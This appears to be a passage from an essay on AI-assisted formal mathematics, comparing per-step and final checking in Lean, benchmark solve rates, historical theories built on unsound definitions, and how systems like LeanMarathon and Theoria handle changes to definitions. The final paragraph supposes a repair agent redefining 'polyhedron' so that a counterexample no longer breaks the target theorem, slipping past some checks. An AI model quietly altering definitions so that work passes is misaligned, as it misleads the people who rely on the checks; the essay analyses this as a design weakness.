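The extra work caused by checking only the final result depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and each attempt at a step has a 99% chance of being right. If a checker tests each step as it is written, the author redoes only the wrong ones and writes about 101 steps on average. If the checker gives a single yes or no at the end and the author has to start over after each failure, the average is about 273 steps. At 90% reliability per step, the averages are 111 steps and almost 3.8 million.

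This overstates the advantage of checking every step, because a final check in Lean shows where the proof failed and the author can repair that part. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that a misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but that readers can more often repair such errors when the proof has a clear strategy. So 37% is the chance that the argument contains no error, and the chance that its main idea works may be much higher.

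Checking every step also doesn't show that the definitions are as intended. If a theorem rests on 20 new definitions, and each independently has a 0.99 probability of being as intended, the chance that all of them are is about 82%. This is why LeanMarathon has an agent compare the target theorems with the source paper before any proving begins. If a target is wrong, every lemma the Workers prove for it is wasted.

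### Solve rates with and without Lean

*Formal Conjectures* gives a rough measure of how much checking along the way helps. Language models tried to prove 100 fixed Lean statements under two conditions. In one, they wrote a complete proof in a single turn, and Lean checked only the finished proof. In the other, they could use Lean while they worked.

| Model | Single turn | With Lean and other tools |
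|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |

The gains are far larger than the variation between runs, which was about one or two points in the single-turn condition. But Lean may not account for all of them, because the models with tools could also edit files, run other commands, and make many attempts, while the others had only one attempt. The figures with tools also come from one run each, while the single-turn figures are averages of ten.

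Other results on the same statements also support early checking. AlphaProof, a small model with 3 billion parameters, proved 48.7% of them with its larger search budget. AlphaProof Nexus, which has Gemini 3.1 Pro sketch a proof and passes parts of it to AlphaProof, proved 66.0%, while Gemini alone proved 22.2% in a single turn.

All these statements and their definitions were fixed in advance, so the figures don't measure whether a model can improve a definition. The same is true of a companion set of 100 open problems. The first runs, with modest budgets, solved none of them. *Formal Conjectures* has since reclassified 17 as solved, 13 of them with a formal proof.

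Taylor writes that a paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations typically divides into five or six largely independent parts that have to fit together at the end. He and his collaborators formalize the parts as "checkpoints", which lets them take bigger risks with the rest. His example supports checking each finished part, but he doesn't suggest checking every line as it is written.

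### Theories that began without sound definitions

Some of the most productive mathematics would have failed an early check. To find the slope of y = x², Newton and Leibniz in effect increased x by an infinitely small amount dx and divided the change in y by dx:

((x + dx)² − x²)/dx = 2x + dx.

They then dropped the last term and got 2x. The division requires that dx is not 0, but dropping the term treats it as 0. Lean would reject that step. If someone instead added both dx = 0 and dx ≠ 0 as assumptions, Lean would accept a proof of anything, because the assumptions contradict each other.

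The calculus worked anyway, although Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) note in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that it took two centuries to become rigorous by modern standards. In Robinson's theory of infinitely small numbers, the last step legitimately rounds 2x + dx to the nearest ordinary number.

Weatherall and Wolfson give the Dirac delta function as another example. Physicists described it as a function that is 0 everywhere except at one point but has an area of 1 under its graph. No function meets this description, so a literal Lean definition would be empty, like the definition of the wedged numbers. In the 1940s Laurent Schwartz found a sound definition, in which the delta assigns to each smooth function its value at 0.

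Italian algebraic geometry is a more mixed case. From the 1880s to the 1930s, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and others classified algebraic surfaces, largely by geometric insight, and later geometers confirmed the classification with modern methods. But the school's foundations were too loose to settle disputes about its proofs. Enriques and Severi both published faulty algebraic proofs of a central theorem about families of curves, which Poincaré proved by other means in 1910. A sound algebraic proof became possible only with schemes, because it needs the kind of information that schemes keep and varieties lose, such as the difference between x² = 0 and x = 0. Some of the school's claims were false, including one of Severi's about collections of points on a surface, which David Mumford refuted in 1968.

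These cases are a strong objection to requiring every step to pass a checker, because the early authors had no sound definitions to give it. They are a weaker objection to a formal outline with gaps, since Leibniz could have left dx undefined, assumed rules such as d(uv) = u dv + v du, and checked what followed from them. The danger is that the assumed rules may contradict each other unnoticed, as the logician Gottlob Frege's axioms did until Bertrand Russell pointed out the contradiction in 1902. The historical cases are also a biased sample, since people remember the unsound theories that turned out well.

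### Is correctness what makes a proof valuable?

William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians' work is "finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics". He thought the controversy over Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem by massive computation had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand why it was true. He compared this to beginners with computers, who print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't want the list.

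Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof's epistemic value. They call a proof formally correct if it can be translated into some formal system, and they use "epistemic value" to mean whatever makes a proof serve its purpose in mathematical practice.

The argument that a correct proof is not enough is that it may establish something no mathematician has a reason to care about, or may be impossible for anyone to understand. Weatherall and Wolfson also think that the most important work is often finding definitions. They quote the geometer Yuri Manin, who wrote that insufficient definitions are usually the main difficulty in checking a proof. Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge that few people who build proof assistants would disagree with any of this.

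Their argument against necessity is more contentious. They concede that they can't give an example of an accepted proof that no formal system could express, and they doubt one is possible. They see formal logic as a theory of what mathematicians do, so if such a proof did appear, they would expect logicians to invent a new system for it. On this view, calling a proof wrong because it doesn't fit a formal system is like saying that Mercury made a mistake when its orbit departed from Newton's predictions.

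Their best evidence is a set of errors that led to new mathematics. Poincaré once claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as the three-dimensional sphere must be that sphere. He then found a counterexample, now known as the dodecahedral space. The corrected claim, now called the Poincaré conjecture, adds the condition that every loop in the space can shrink to a point. It occupied topologists for a century until Grigori Perelman proved it.

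One objection is that a failed argument isn't a proof and so can't show what makes proofs valuable. Weatherall and Wolfson reply that the value lies in the whole process of making, testing and refining arguments, though they accept that mathematicians ultimately need correct ones. This seems right, but it supports tolerating errors more than leaving them undetected. Poincaré's false claim became fruitful when he found the counterexample, and a checker or an automatic search for counterexamples might have made that happen sooner. His case does count against a system that discards a false claim as soon as it fails.

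Weatherall and Wolfson also think that definitions and conjectures should come from mathematicians, and that AI-written mathematics contributes only if it gets people to think about it. The definition of collision systems met that standard, since Bosch and Shelley spent days reworking what Pharos had written.

### How Klowden and Tao divide the work

Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao expect informal and checked reasoning to become more separate. They describe deductive proof as the core of mathematics, surrounded by a "penumbra" of other reasoning about why the argument works, whether it extends to other cases, and why anyone should pursue the question. Human authors tend to supply some of this as they write. A system trained only for formal correctness may produce proofs that pass every check but convey much less insight than readers expect. Klowden and Tao call these proofs "odorless" because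 experienced mathematicians often judge an argument by its "smell" before they check the details.

Computers would increasingly take over the deductive work, including the steps that papers now leave to the reader, and people would give more attention to heuristics, experiments and the choice of questions. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes a similar prediction that Tao made in 2014. He said mathematicians might one day write papers in a language that a computer could check, and occasionally get an error because it could not follow a step.

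Klowden and Tao think reliable checking could make speculation safer. In the 1990s, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed that mathematicians develop a field of "theoretical mathematics", where people could publish conjectures and incomplete arguments, labelled as such. Most mathematicians reacted badly, partly because they had seen the poor work that loose standards can produce, and Thurston's essay was one of the replies. If machines can quickly separate proved claims from unproved ones, a speculative paper is less likely to mislead anyone.

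Klowden and Tao's plan depends on formalization taking little effort. They estimated that formalizing a proof takes five to ten times as long as writing it, but the 11-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that this figure is already out of date. Checking whether a definition is suitable has not become easier in the same way. They also propose that people should not rely on AI to create anything that the available human or automatic reviewers cannot verify. Applied to definitions, this rule would let AI systems introduce only as many new concepts as mathematicians have time to assess.

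### Who can change a definition?

Each approach handles a proposed change to a definition differently.

| Approach | Who can propose a change | Possible evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step checked (AlphaProof) | Only people outside the search | A disproof, or repeated failure to find a proof | The people who maintain the statement |
| Proof as a reward (Aggarwal and colleagues' system) | The conjecturing agent, by combining the quantities it has | The fit to the data, and whether the prover succeeds | People who interpret the output |
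| Free exploration, then a check (Aletheia) | The system or a person, at any time | Anything, including analogy and examples | Whoever writes and reviews the final statement |
| Formal outline (LeanMarathon) | Workers report problems, and a repair agent edits | A counterexample, a failed proof or a conflict with the paper | An automatic gate, with people setting the targets |
| Audited prose (Theoria) | The model that rewrites the solution | A published source, a calculation or the problem's text | Language-model judges |

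AlphaProof receives the definitions along with the theorem and cannot change them. A goal it cannot close may point to a missing condition, as the goal N ≤ n does in Cauchy's argument about continuous functions. But the search moves on to another branch, and the hint is lost unless a person reads the record. In Aggarwal and colleagues' system, the agent can combine the eight quantities but cannot redefine them.

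Free exploration makes new definitions easiest to introduce, but it also makes the final check harder to trust. Checking a proof against a formal statement written beforehand, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes, works only when the definitions are settled. If a system changes a definition along the way, the earlier statement won't include the change, so someone has to formalize the new definition afterward and persuade others that it is the right one.

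Theoria requires a justification for an altered definition. It can accept an unstated convention only if specialists would assume it by default and it has a published source. A new definition has no published source, so it cannot enter this way. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, 40 of the 51 certified answers that relied on a convention were correct (78.4%), compared with 52 of the 54 that did not (96.3%). The questions in the two groups differed, so the conventions may not be the cause. Saldivar and Slivinski also warn that a term's meaning can change gradually over several steps, each acceptable on its own, without any judge noticing. Lean prevents this because a name in a Lean file refers to the same definition throughout.

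LeanMarathon has the most developed procedure. A Worker cannot alter the statement it has to prove, but it can file a report that cites a counterexample or a failed attempt. A repair agent, which can also read the source paper, then edits the affected part of the outline. If the edit breaks a finished proof, the agent must replace the whole proof with a placeholder, and a Worker starts again. The repair agent must classify each defect as a departure from the paper or a gap in the paper. Neither category fits a paper that says what its author meant but would be better with a different concept.

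Suppose the target theorem were Euler's formula, the source used Legendre's definition of a polyhedron and Cauchy's proof, and a Worker found the picture frame as a counterexample. The repair agent could trace the failure to the flattening step. It couldn't add a condition to the target theorem, because only people can set targets, but it could change the definition of "polyhedron" to exclude the frame. The automatic gate might accept this, since it checks things like whether the code compiles and whether the ordinary-language proofs cite the same lemmas as the formal ones. The agent that compares the targets with the paper would miss the change because it runs before the proving starts. Comparator, the tool that compares definitions with a trusted copy, would catch it. But to get from the frame to V − E + F = 2 − 2g, the system would need a person to set a new target theorem.
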